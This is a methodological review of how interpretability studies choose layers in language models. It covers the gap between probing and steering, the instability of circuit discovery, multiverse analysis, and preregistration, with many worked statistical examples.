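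The reverse inference has a similar problem. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) uses truthfulness as its example and argues that a successful edit at a site is not, by itself, evidence that the behaviour is located there. It proposes judging a site by the best possible intervention there, which the researchers found by turning the search into an ordinary fine-tuning problem.

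Locating information can still be useful. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of knowledge editing and unlearning (making a model forget something) often report much better results from localisation than from choosing components at random. It suggests this is because these studies mostly concern facts, which depend on feed-forward parts whose role changes little during further training. But a location can be better than a random choice without being the best place to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled unlearning experiment in which the researchers could accurately identify where they had put the information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better.

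### Probe accuracy as a guide to where to steer

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compares probing and steering layer by layer in speech transcription models that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers trained probes to read a speaker's sex, age or accent at 25 points in each model (the input to the first layer and the output of each of the 24 layers). They then steered recordings from the group with more errors towards the group with fewer, and measured the change in the share of words the model got wrong.

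In Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy for sex and the benefit of steering was 0.004. Probing worked best at layer index 9 and steering at index 23. In HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation for age was 0.64, with probing best at index 13 and steering at index 12. These results used a difference of averages as the steering vector. Steering along the probe's own direction gave correlations of −0.29 for sex in Whisper and 0.51 for age in HuBERT, but the second figure came from a different set of recordings.

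These results show that the best layer for probing is not always the best for steering. Probes may still narrow the search in some models. But a researcher can't tell in advance whether a new model will behave like Whisper or HuBERT, so the steering sweep is still necessary.

The individual correlations are less certain than they look. In Whisper, the difference in error rate between men and women was only 0.76 percentage points, and steering for sex reduced errors by about 0.22 to 0.24 points in the clearest results. With effects this small, the ranking of layers by steering benefit may be mostly noise, in which case it wouldn't correlate with anything. The HuBERT result has a p-value of 0.0014, but this may be too low because neighbouring layers give similar results, and two smooth curves over the same layers can rise and fall together by chance.

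Bourrel and colleagues also show why a researcher shouldn't use a second probe to check whether steering worked. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering men's recordings towards women's raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%, but the error rate for those recordings rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, a study of emotion in three models that handle text, audio and images. The best layers for probing and steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. The probe score mainly measured how well probes trained on audio or images could read emotion in text. Before extending the study to all three models, the researchers decided to count probing and steering as separate if their curves had a correlation below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The correlations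 were between 0.36 and 0.55, so only the second criterion was met, and the researchers made it the primary one. Their rule allowed this, but a reader who gave more weight to the correlations would conclude that layers good for probing also tend to be good for steering.

The distance between two peaks can be misleading when one of the curves is nearly flat. In the Qwen model, the probe peaked at layer 27 and steering at layer 20, but the probe had already reached 95% of its peak score by layer 20. A rule that took the earliest layer within 5% of the probe's maximum would have selected layer 20, the best layer for steering.

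Wang and colleagues also report that steering in the right zone is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares steering four layers at once with steering one. Moving a single-layer intervention from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the effect about sevenfold, from 0.021 to 0.152, and steering four layers raised it by another factor of 3.6. Even the sevenfold figure is unreliable, because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero and dividing by it can give almost any ratio.

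The recommendation to steer at about 50 to 75% of a model's depth is based on three best steering layers, at 48%, 54% and 74%. Three depths picked at random would fall within a range this narrow about 17% of the time. One of the three comes from MiniCPM, where steering four layers at once had no clear effect, so its "best" layer may be partly noise.

### One study with a robust and a fragile conclusion

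*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* covers directions as well as layers. Suppose true and false statements differ equally, on average, along two dimensions of the activations, but statements within each group vary much more along the second. A good probe relies mostly on the first dimension, where the groups overlap less. The difference between the groups' averages gives both dimensions equal weight. If the model uses both, steering along the probe's direction may leave out much of what affects its behaviour.

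The researchers built a series of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ describes how much examples of the same class vary, and I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, w(λ) corrects less for that variation and turns towards Δμ. The researchers scaled every direction to the same length and compared steering effects while holding the side effect on neutral text fixed.

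The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using one layer in each at about 44% of its depth. In all six cases, the best probe used a much smaller λ than the best steering direction. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness they steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of averages. In Gemma, the difference of averages was a poor truth probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, but steered well.

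The sweep of ten layers per model shows that no reasonable choice of layer would have reversed this conclusion. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of averages didn't steer at all. In four of the 59, the range of near-best probes overlapped with the range of near-best steering directions, and excluding these leaves 55. The 60 combinations aren't independent, because they come from only three models and two concepts.

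The exact best steering direction is much less stable. The researchers also tested whether any direction in the series steers at least 10% better than the difference of averages. For truthfulness, none did at their chosen layers in any of the three models. In Llama, the best direction had 0.99 times the effect of the difference of averages at the chosen layer, 14, but 1.27 times the effect at layer 16. Across the whole sweep, at least one direction passed the 10% threshold at 9 of the 30 combinations of model and layer. If the researchers had instead fixed layer 16 in advance, for equally good reasons, they would have reported the opposite result for Llama.

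For sentiment, an intermediate direction did better than the difference of averages at every layer where the latter steered at all. But this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering at the main layer. A layer sweep can therefore show a result holding at every layer without revealing that it depends on another choice, such as which texts are used.

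Other results in the paper come from one layer per model. Steering towards "I don't know" turned 18 to 44% of uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 2 to 5% of confident ones. The researchers say they don't know how their conclusions about this steering would change at other depths. Probes transferred between models more reliably than steering directions did, but the sweep did not cover these transfers either.

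The sweep also provides one of the best tests of probe accuracy as a way to choose a layer. These are some of the results for Llama, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | Truthfulness: best probe's AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: best probe's AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
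| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

(The steering effects are for the difference of averages. The two concepts use different scales.)

From layer 10 to layer 28, the probe scores hardly change, while the steering effect nearly vanishes for truthfulness and almost quadruples for sentiment. The researchers set a separate limit on side effects for each layer, so part of the rise for sentiment may come from stronger steering at later layers. Those limits can't explain the fall for truthfulness, because the limit was higher at layer 28 than at the early layers.

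Even so, choosing the layer with the best probe would have worked fairly well. Across the six combinations of model and concept, steering at that layer gave 68–94% of the largest effect in the sweep. But it is risky to treat layers with similar probe scores as interchangeable. For truthfulness in Gemma, the best probe scored 0.971 at layer 24 and 0.964 at layer 27, but the steering effect fell from 0.381 to 0.046.

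### Why readable information may not affect the output

Probe accuracy can't be used to rank layers if it is perfect at all of them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe on the full activations was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, while single-layer interventions had the largest effect at layer 5.

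Information can also remain readable at a place the model no longer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors for the objects affected the answer, even though probes could barely read the count from them. By the final layer, probes could easily read the count from these vectors, but changing them had little effect. The researchers suggest that attention had already moved the count to the separate token the model uses for its answer. Someone who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene on the objects would have picked the final layer, where intervening did little.

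Some of what a probe reads may never affect the behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an SAE to divide a probe's information into features that the model's output also depends on and features that only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the behaviour, which fits the earlier finding from amnesic probing that probe accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model uses the information.

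In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a similar gap over the course of training in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training points each. In every model, probes scored at least 0.99 from the earliest point, after 1,000 training steps. Xun then steered along the probe's direction at the site chosen for probing. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. It was harmful in four early ones and helpful in only one, and the helpful effect was gone by the next training point.

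Xun's data support the claim that a direction that reads a property well often fails to steer at the same site. They don't establish Xun's broader conclusion that models become readable long before they become steerable. Xun didn't steer at other layers or along the difference of averages, which usually worked better than the best probe direction for truthfulness in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the two largest models, the measurements were also too noisy to detect even an effect as large as the biggest one in the study.

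The early probe scores may not show much learning either, since probes can pick up differences between prompts even in untrained networks. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

### Bias heads that were not in the late layers

A locating method can also point to different layers when another researcher fills in details the original paper left open. DiffHeads (Han et al., 2026) is a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias and switching them off. It scores each head separately on a model's fair and unfair answers and selects heads that score high only on the unfair ones. Han and colleagues reported that these heads were concentrated in late layers.

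Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the analysis on a Qwen and a Llama model. The score depends on how strongly a head's output points in a reference direction, but the original paper doesn't specify whether that direction comes from the head's own layer or from the final layer. Alam tried both, and also used two rules for labelling answers as fair or unfair, which makes eight combinations with the two models. None of them showed a concentration in late layers. The results for the main labelling rule were:

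| Model and source of the reference direction | Average layer of the bias score | Average expected by chance | Share in the last four layers | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, head's own layer | 11.7 | 13.5 | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen, final layer | 13.6 | 13.5 | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama, head's own layer | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama, final layer | 13.1 | 15.5 | 9.9% | 12.5% |

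In Qwen, the early-layer pattern disappears when the reference comes from the final layer, so it would be wrong to replace the original claim with "bias is in the early layers". Alam also used compressed versions of the models and only 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in Han and colleagues' study. The scores were consistent when Alam split the data in half, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the different results, but a third interpretation of the method might still reproduce the original finding.

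Switching off the selected heads didn't support the original account either. The questions asked the model to choose between two groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and Alam counted an answer as unfair if the model picked one. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76% to 78% with one set of heads switched off and to 87% with the other. The two sets came from the two reference directions and shared only two of their ten heads.

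In Llama, intervening on one set reduced unfair answers from 71% to 58%, but 31% of the answers were then unclassifiable, many more than before. Alam attributes the apparent improvement to damaged output and excludes it.

### Searching until two methods agree

A less careful researcher could have kept that Llama result and reported that locating and intervening agreed. Agreement between two methods is usually good evidence because each can make up for the other's weaknesses, but it becomes weak evidence when a researcher tries several versions of one method and stops at the first that matches the other method.

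Suppose a probe works best at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, and the researcher counts steering as agreeing if its best layer is within two layers of that. If the best steering layer were random, it would fall in that range about 16% of the time (5 layers out of 32). If the researcher tried five unrelated versions of steering, the chance that at least one agreed would be about 57%. Different versions are usually related, which lowers this figure, but best layers also tend to fall near the middle, which raises it.

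When probing and steering point to different layers, a researcher may reasonably wonder whether the probe was too simple, the steering too weak or the token position wrong. Few would check any of these if the layers matched. This is another forking path, and the researcher may not notice it. Because only the disagreements get corrected, the two methods appear to agree more often in published work than they really do.

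A better approach is to choose the layer using the outcome the claim is about. Bajwa and Poesio selected their detection and steering layers separately, and they used five neighbouring layers for steering instead of one because the steering effect was spread over several.

If the claim is that two methods agree on a layer, the researcher needs to choose both methods, and decide how close their layers must be to count as agreement, before seeing the second set of results. The same condition applies to Robbani's patching effect at layer 11. A researcher who has already tried several versions can still publish the full curve for each one, including those that pointed to other layers.

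## Running every defensible choice: multiverse analysis

A researcher who publishes every curve they produced still shows only the versions they tried. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists every defensible way to do the analysis, runs them all, and reports all the results. Psychologists developed the method to deal with researcher degrees of freedom. It is practical for interpretability because fitting another probe takes seconds, but it assumes that the options are different ways of answering the same question, which may not be true of a network's layers.

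### From one result to all of them

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the term "multiverse analysis" by reanalysing a study of whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle. (Gelman and Loken had discussed the same study.) The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious.

Steegen et al. identified five decisions behind this result, including which days count as fertile, who counts as single and whom to exclude. They took the alternatives from published papers, mostly by the researchers who reported the result. For the first sample, the options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications, or complete sets of analytic choices. Removing self-contradictory combinations leaves 120, and the result was significant in 7 of them. In a second, larger sample, it was significant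 in 88 of 210.

Sorting the results by choice shows which choices they are sensitive to. In the second sample, the effect depended heavily on how women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. When Steegen et al. counted them as being in a relationship, the effect mostly disappeared. A clearer question would remove this choice and cut the 210 specifications to 70. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and recommend doing it through better measurement or better theory. In probing, a good theory of which token carries the truth of a statement would also reduce the number of specifications. Fixing the analysis in advance would leave all 120 specifications defensible and show readers the result of only one.

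### Testing the whole curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), a working paper that led to a journal article in 2020, proposed a similar method with a graph and a significance test. The graph sorts the results from smallest to largest and marks, under each one, the choices that produced it. The researcher includes only specifications that fit the theory, are likely to be statistically valid and don't duplicate one another.

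Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a much-disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 pointed in that direction, though only 37 were significant. Because all the specifications use the same hurricanes, they would tend to agree even if names made no difference. To measure this tendency, the researchers shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. The shuffled data produced agreement at least as lopsided as in the real data often enough to give p = 0.156, and 425 of the 500 shuffles produced at least 37 significant results.

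A second example held up much better. In a field experiment, employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names. The effect had the same direction in all 90 specifications and was significant in 85. Fewer than 0.2% of shuffles produced that many significant results. The shared direction alone would have given only p = 0.125.

The same caution applies to an effect that has the same sign at all 32 layers of a model, because neighbouring layers overlap so much. The remedy resembles the max-statistic permutation test described earlier, but instead of the best layer's effect, the researcher compares the median effect or the share of significant layers with results from shuffled data.

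### A small example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model represents the truth of statements in a way that carries over to new topics. They could defend five layer depths, two token rules (the last token, or an average over all tokens) and two types of probe, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 specifications. They run all 20, and the result is positive in 12 and negative in 8.

The modal share is the proportion of specifications that give the most common answer, here 12/20 = 0.60. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different answers. If N is the number of specifications and n(c) is the number that give answer c,

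F = 1 − Σ n(c) × (n(c) − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

For this team, the flip rate is F = 1 − (12 × 11 + 8 × 7) / (20 × 19) = 0.505. Two researchers who each picked one of the 20 specifications would disagree about half the time. With only two possible answers and 20 specifications, the flip rate can't exceed 0.526, the value for a 10–10 split, so a 60% majority is almost as unstable as a tie. Even if 18 of the 20 agreed, the flip rate would be 0.189.

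These numbers don't show what causes the disagreement. To find out, the team can calculate the flip rate using only pairs that share a particular setting. If g stands for a value of that setting, such as one of the five depths,

F(within) = 1 − Σ n(g,c) × (n(g,c) − 1) / Σ n(g) × (n(g) − 1)

Suppose all 12 positive results come from the three deepest layers and all 8 negative ones from the other two. The flip rate within a depth is then zero, and the team can clearly conclude that truth becomes readable about halfway through the model. But the same 12–8 split could arise if all ten specifications that use the last token are positive and only two of the ten that average over tokens are. Holding the token rule fixed would lower the flip rate to 0.178, and the result would depend mainly on how the team handled tokens.

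### One behaviour, found in early layers and in late ones

*Explanation Multiplicity* applies these measures to a claim about layers. Its author, Ajay Mahale, wanted to know whether companies could use interpretability results to document how their AI systems work, as the EU's AI Act might require. Such evidence would be of little use if two competent analysts using the same tools on the same system reached different conclusions.

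The study uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and one much-studied task. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The study applies circuit discovery, a method for finding a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward parts that accounts for a behaviour. The method estimates how much each of the model's 32,491 connections matters, usually with a fast approximation to activation patching, and keeps those that matter most.

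Mahale varied seven settings, taking every option from published code:

- how to score the connections,
- what to put in place of the activations that the method removes,
- how to build the contrasting prompts,
- how to measure the change in output,
- how strict a threshold to use,
- which wording of the prompt to use, and
- which random sample of prompts to use.

In this design, researchers vary the other settings and report the layer as a finding instead of choosing it, whereas in the example of the 20 probes, depth was one of the choices.

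The planned grid had 18,480 specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether few or many components take part. The counts were:

| Layers | Few components | Moderate number | Many components | Share of all claims |
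|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 47.9% |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 | 8.5% |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 43.6% |

The full claim flipped on 73.2% of pairs; the maximum with nine possible claims is about 89%. The most common claim had a 41.1% share, well below the 80% that Mahale set as the loosest standard for official documentation. The claim about layers, taken alone, flipped on 57.3% of pairs. An analyst who chose one specification would have been almost as likely to report late layers as early ones.

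The table suggests that much of this contradiction comes from circuit size. Of the circuits with few components, 74% point to late layers, while 84% of those with many components point to early ones. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, every specification of the same size led to the same claim. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections also touches every component and can get only one label. Some of the largest circuits may therefore reveal little about the model, because "early layers" may partly reflect how the program labels a circuit that includes nearly everything.

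When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the claim about layers still flipped on 27.1% of pairs, down from 57.3%, so circuit size explains much of the disagreement. But the 27.1% average includes the two largest sizes, where nothing flips. At every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the full claim flipped on 34 to 58% of pairs. Analysts who look for small circuits, which are easier to understand, would therefore disagree on more than 27.1% of pairs.

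Agreeing on one setting would help only modestly. Fixing how the change in output is measured lowered the flip rate of the full claim from 73.2% to 59.4%, but fixing any other single setting left it above 70%. Using the same random sample of prompts made almost no difference. Mahale concludes that no single standard would solve the problem. Agreeing on two settings together might help more, because the size of the circuit strongly affected the claim and depended mostly on the combination of what replaces the removed activations and how the contrasting prompts are built.

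The 73.2% figure is specific to this grid. In 52.3% of the specifications, no circuit met the threshold, and these failures were very uneven. With one measure of the change in output, only 0.3% of specifications failed, while with another 77.9% did. As a result, the first measure supplied 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

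Discovered circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with the full claim flipping on 27.5% of pairs against 42.3%. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. Above that, random circuits agree more often because they include almost everything. If Mahale had ignored size, discovered circuits would have appeared less stable than random ones, with the claim flipping on 73.2% of pairs against 67.7%. Any multiverse analysis that pools circuits of different sizes could produce the same error.

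### Are layers interchangeable?

A flip rate is only informative if the specifications are about equally good ways to answer the same question. Different choices of layer often don't meet this condition. Probes at layers 1 and 16 read the model at different stages of its computation, so different results may just reflect how the model works.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, raised this problem for psychology. They simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression, then analysed the data in 1,216 ways without asking which of them made sense. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant. A reader would have concluded that inflammation hardly affects depression. But many of the analyses were unsuitable. Half of them controlled for fatigue, which in this simulation is caused by both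 inflammation and depression, so controlling for it distorts the estimated relationship between them.

They then kept only the options they could justify. Because a real researcher might not know what role fatigue plays, they ran two multiverses of six specifications each. In the one that matched the simulation, all six effects were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16, falling short of 0.20 because of imperfect measurement. In the other, all six were close to zero. The estimated effect therefore depended on the role assumed for fatigue, which the pooled median had hidden.

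A researcher therefore has to decide, for each choice, whether the options are equivalent, clearly unequal or uncertain. Applied to layers, their advice looks like this:

| The options are | Example with layers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Layers 14 and 15, where a probe finds almost the same direction | Put both in one multiverse |
| Not equivalent | Layer 1 and layer 16, when the claim is about the truth of whole sentences | Leave the worse option out, or analyse it separately |
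| Uncertain | Layers 12 and 20 of an unfamiliar model | Run a separate multiverse at each and compare them |

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe several ways options can be unequal, and layers can differ in all of them. One layer may give a noisier measurement of the same property than another. It may also give a less precise estimate, as when a steering vector of fixed length is a weaker intervention at a late layer. Or choosing a different layer may change the question being tested, as with the early and later truth probes that ranked negated statements in opposite ways.

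Averaging over layers misleads most in this last case. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.05 on negated statements at eight layers and 0.95 at another eight. The average is 0.50, the same as for a probe that performs at chance at all 16 layers. A modal share would do no better, because the probe would count as working at exactly half the layers.

Here the result is the curve over depth, so the researcher should report the whole curve instead of reducing it to one number. A multiverse analysis can still test the curve by redrawing it for every combination of token rule, probe type and training set, to see whether the change from inverted to correct always happens at about the same depth. The finding is solid if the change moves only from layer 11 to layer 13 between versions, but if it moves from layer 5 to layer 25, the study doesn't support a claim about depth, even though each curve may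 look convincing by itself.

Averaging is more reasonable when the researcher cares about a property of the model and has no reason to prefer any layer within a range. In the previous section's comparison of probing and steering directions, for example, the main result held in all but one of 60 cases, so "nearly everywhere" is a fair summary.

Researchers who decide which layers are equivalent could exclude the ones with awkward results. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers have to justify each decision with theory or evidence. They also allow some checks on the data that don't use the outcome. In their simulation, they judged a doubtful measure of inflammation by its correlation with the other measures, without looking at depression, the outcome. Similarly, a researcher choosing layers could compare probe directions at neighbouring layers in the training data, without looking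 at test scores.

This advice is stricter than that of Steegen et al., who want a multiverse to include every plausible option, not only the most plausible ones. They agree that varying a choice is uninformative when one option is clearly the best. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a more recent guide, observes that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom rest on strong theory. That describes most choices of layer, so the uncertain category will probably be the largest. For those layers, keeping depth separate from the other choices has no downside and avoids deciding the matter in advance.

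### Different circuits might share one mechanism

Another reply to *Explanation Multiplicity* is that unstable circuits need not mean unstable explanations. A network may contain many overlapping sets of connections that carry out the same computation, and each specification may pick out a different one. Mahale cites a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, which found that when the inputs for a task were changed, circuit discovery returned circuits with different structures that did the same thing.

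The circuits in Mahale's study differed in structure, with the median pair sharing only 4% of their combined connections. To see whether they did the same thing, Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

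That conclusion is too strong for some of the circuits. The smallest were correct on about 51% of prompts, close to chance for a choice between two names. Circuits that hardly perform the task can't be versions of one mechanism, but they aren't evidence of different mechanisms either. The largest circuits were correct on about 95% of prompts. Their low kappa means that they made their few mistakes on different prompts, and they could still work the same way on the rest.

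Even if all the circuits shared a mechanism, they would not support the claim about layers. If a set of connections in early layers and a set in late layers can each account for the behaviour, neither circuit shows that the behaviour belongs to the layers it was found in.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in networks small enough to check completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a combination of simple logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 possible explanations. In a second test, they started from two ways of computing "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network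 that matched them. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 when each hidden layer had two neurons to 910,000 when each had five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was unused. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in language models. They think anyone who believes this should have to show it.

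Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data couldn't determine it. This matters little for layers if the researcher only wants to change a model's behaviour, since any layer that works will do. But a researcher who claims that a model computes truth at layer 14 needs evidence against the alternatives, and a perfect score at layer 14 doesn't provide it.

Circuits can also change when only the data change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) drew 100 samples with replacement from each original dataset and searched for a circuit in each sample. On average across three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. Circuits were less stable in a 1-billion-parameter Llama than in GPT-2 small.

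Part of the reason is that a connection's importance varies between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average, and with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the average. A larger dataset or a better approximation would reduce this noise, but neither would help if the network contains several equally good circuits. They say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

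Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the overlap between one version's circuit and a typical circuit fell to 9% on one task and 7% on another. The 7% is less alarming than it sounds because the circuits for that task had only 3 to 12 connections, so replacing a few of them changes the overlap a lot. Those circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, which makes them poor explanations even if they were stable.

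As a rough standard, the study suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. This could be too strict for a claim about layers, because two circuits may share few connections and still lie in the same layers. A researcher could instead record the layer each resampled circuit indicates and report how often that layer changes.

### Counting the layers where an effect holds

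A full multiverse is unnecessary when the main worry is the choice of layer. A simpler form is to report the fraction of layers at which an effect is significant and in the predicted direction, as Chen and Chin (2026) do in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. Any team with a layer sweep could do the same.

They studied 13 language models from four families, using a probe that estimates how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical structure. They compared questions such as these:

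- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In the standard grammatical diagram, the compared words are the same distance apart in all three questions. If the probe's distance differs between questions, the model must represent something about the grammar that the diagram leaves out.

Many earlier studies reported such effects at the layer where they were strongest, a practice Chen and Chin call opportunistic. For the distance between "what" and the second subject ("him" or "he"), they looked at two contrasts, each comparing one of the longer constructions with the first question. The two contrasts did not peak at the same layer in any of the 13 models. Reporting each contrast at its own best layer would therefore mean comparing two different places in the network, while using one layer for both would favour one of the contrasts.

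Their main result is that, compared with the first question, the distance between the second subject and its verb was longer in the second question and shorter in the third. Both effects held at a majority of layers in all 13 models after correction for the number of tests, so a lucky choice of layer can't explain them.

The fraction has its own weaknesses. It gives a small effect the same weight as a large one, and with 1,000 sets of questions even a tiny effect can be significant. It also treats neighbouring layers as separate evidence, which is the same problem as counting signs in the hurricane study. Finally, an effect that is strong at 4 of 32 layers scores 12.5%, which looks like a failure even if the effect really is confined to those layers.

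Chen and Chin ran into the last problem in a patching experiment where the effects were concentrated near one layer, so they reported the largest significant effect within a band of three layers. This is still somewhat like picking the best result, but they had placed the band using the probe distances, not the patching results. Plotting effect sizes over all layers would avoid choosing between the two summaries, and the fraction could go in the text.

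### What it costs, and what AI agents change

The time a multiverse analysis takes varies greatly with the method. Testing the 384 sites counted earlier with two types of probe takes 24 layer sweeps (three components × four token rules × two probes). At the speed Lee and colleagues reported, about 30 seconds a sweep, this would take 12 minutes. Steering takes far longer. Hundia and colleagues' 110 settings for each behaviour become 440 if their four sources for the steering vector also count as options.

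Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, discuss the same problem in computational social science, where a single analysis may need special hardware or paid access to a language model. They recommend a "mini-multiverse" that covers only the most important choices. Deciding which choices are important is another researcher degree of freedom, so they want researchers to preregister the list.

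They also recommend reporting the combinations that fail to run. Researchers often change a setting because the program crashed or gave no usable answer, without telling readers. In Mahale's study, the crashed scoring method and the 8,279 specifications without a circuit are useful findings. An analyst who ran into either problem would probably have switched to a setting that worked, and that switch could have changed the layer they reported.

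Multiverse analysis also takes a lot of labour. Somebody has to read the literature for defensible options, write code for each one and check it. Gao and Xiao (2026) show in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that AI agents can now do much of this work. In a pilot, 150 agents independently tested six hypotheses about a financial market in about 25 hours, for $1,558. A similar study with human teams took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work.

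They then built a system that runs a multiverse analysis on a published paper. One agent lists the possible choices, and another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks its work. Across ten published studies, this took hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper. In two of the ten, no valid specification gave a significant result in the original direction. The most robust conclusion held in 78% of valid specifications.

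These studies were in management, finance and economics, but a few details of the pilot suggest what could go wrong if agents listed the defensible layers. The agents considered a narrower range of choices than human teams do, and different models tended to choose different measures. If an agent had learned from past papers that people probe the middle layer, its list might cover only the middle of the network, and running more copies of the same model would not fix that.

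Agents can also disagree because they are answering different questions. On one hypothesis, 95% of the variation came from whether the agents measured trading volume in dollars or in shares, two measures that Del Giudice and Gangestad would not treat as equivalent. Showing the agents five highly rated reports made their answers much more alike, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. If agents all chose layer 14 after reading the same well-known paper, their agreement would look like independent confirmation even though they had only copied the paper's choice.

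## Fixing the layer in advance: preregistration

A multiverse analysis shows the result of every defensible choice. With preregistration, researchers instead write down the layer, or the rule that will pick it, in a dated record before they see the data that will test a claim. The two can be combined, as when Mahale preregistered the grid for *Explanation Multiplicity*. The law requires preregistration for clinical trials, and Maziarz notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that prominent psychology and economics journals now require it. It still seems rare in interpretability, but four studies from 2026 show what it can do for a claim about layers.

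### What to write down

The record needs to cover six things:

- **The candidate layers or the selection rule.** "Layer 14" is enough if the researcher already has a layer in mind. A rule such as "the layer with the best validation score" also needs a way to break ties and any limits on depth.
- **The site.** "Layer 12" can mean the residual stream before or after that layer, and some software counts layers from zero. The record also has to name the component and the token.
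- **The data split.** It should say which examples the researcher will use to choose the layer and which to test the claim, and how to keep related examples on the same side.
- **The outcome.** A steering study could count changed answers or measure how far the model's scores move, and these can rank models differently.
- **The pass mark.** If there are several criteria, the record has to say whether one is enough. Wang and colleagues' rule for separating probing from steering allowed either of two, and only one was met.
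- **What happens if no layer qualifies.** In Said and colleagues' study, some thresholds left no layer at all for certain languages. A researcher without a plan for this will be tempted to loosen the threshold.

### Exploring on one set and testing on another

Researchers who preregister can still explore. On a discovery set, they can sweep every layer, try several probes and change their minds as often as they like. They then write down the plan and run it once on a confirmation set of new examples. If they test only one layer of a 32-layer model on that second set, the p-value needs no correction for the other 31.

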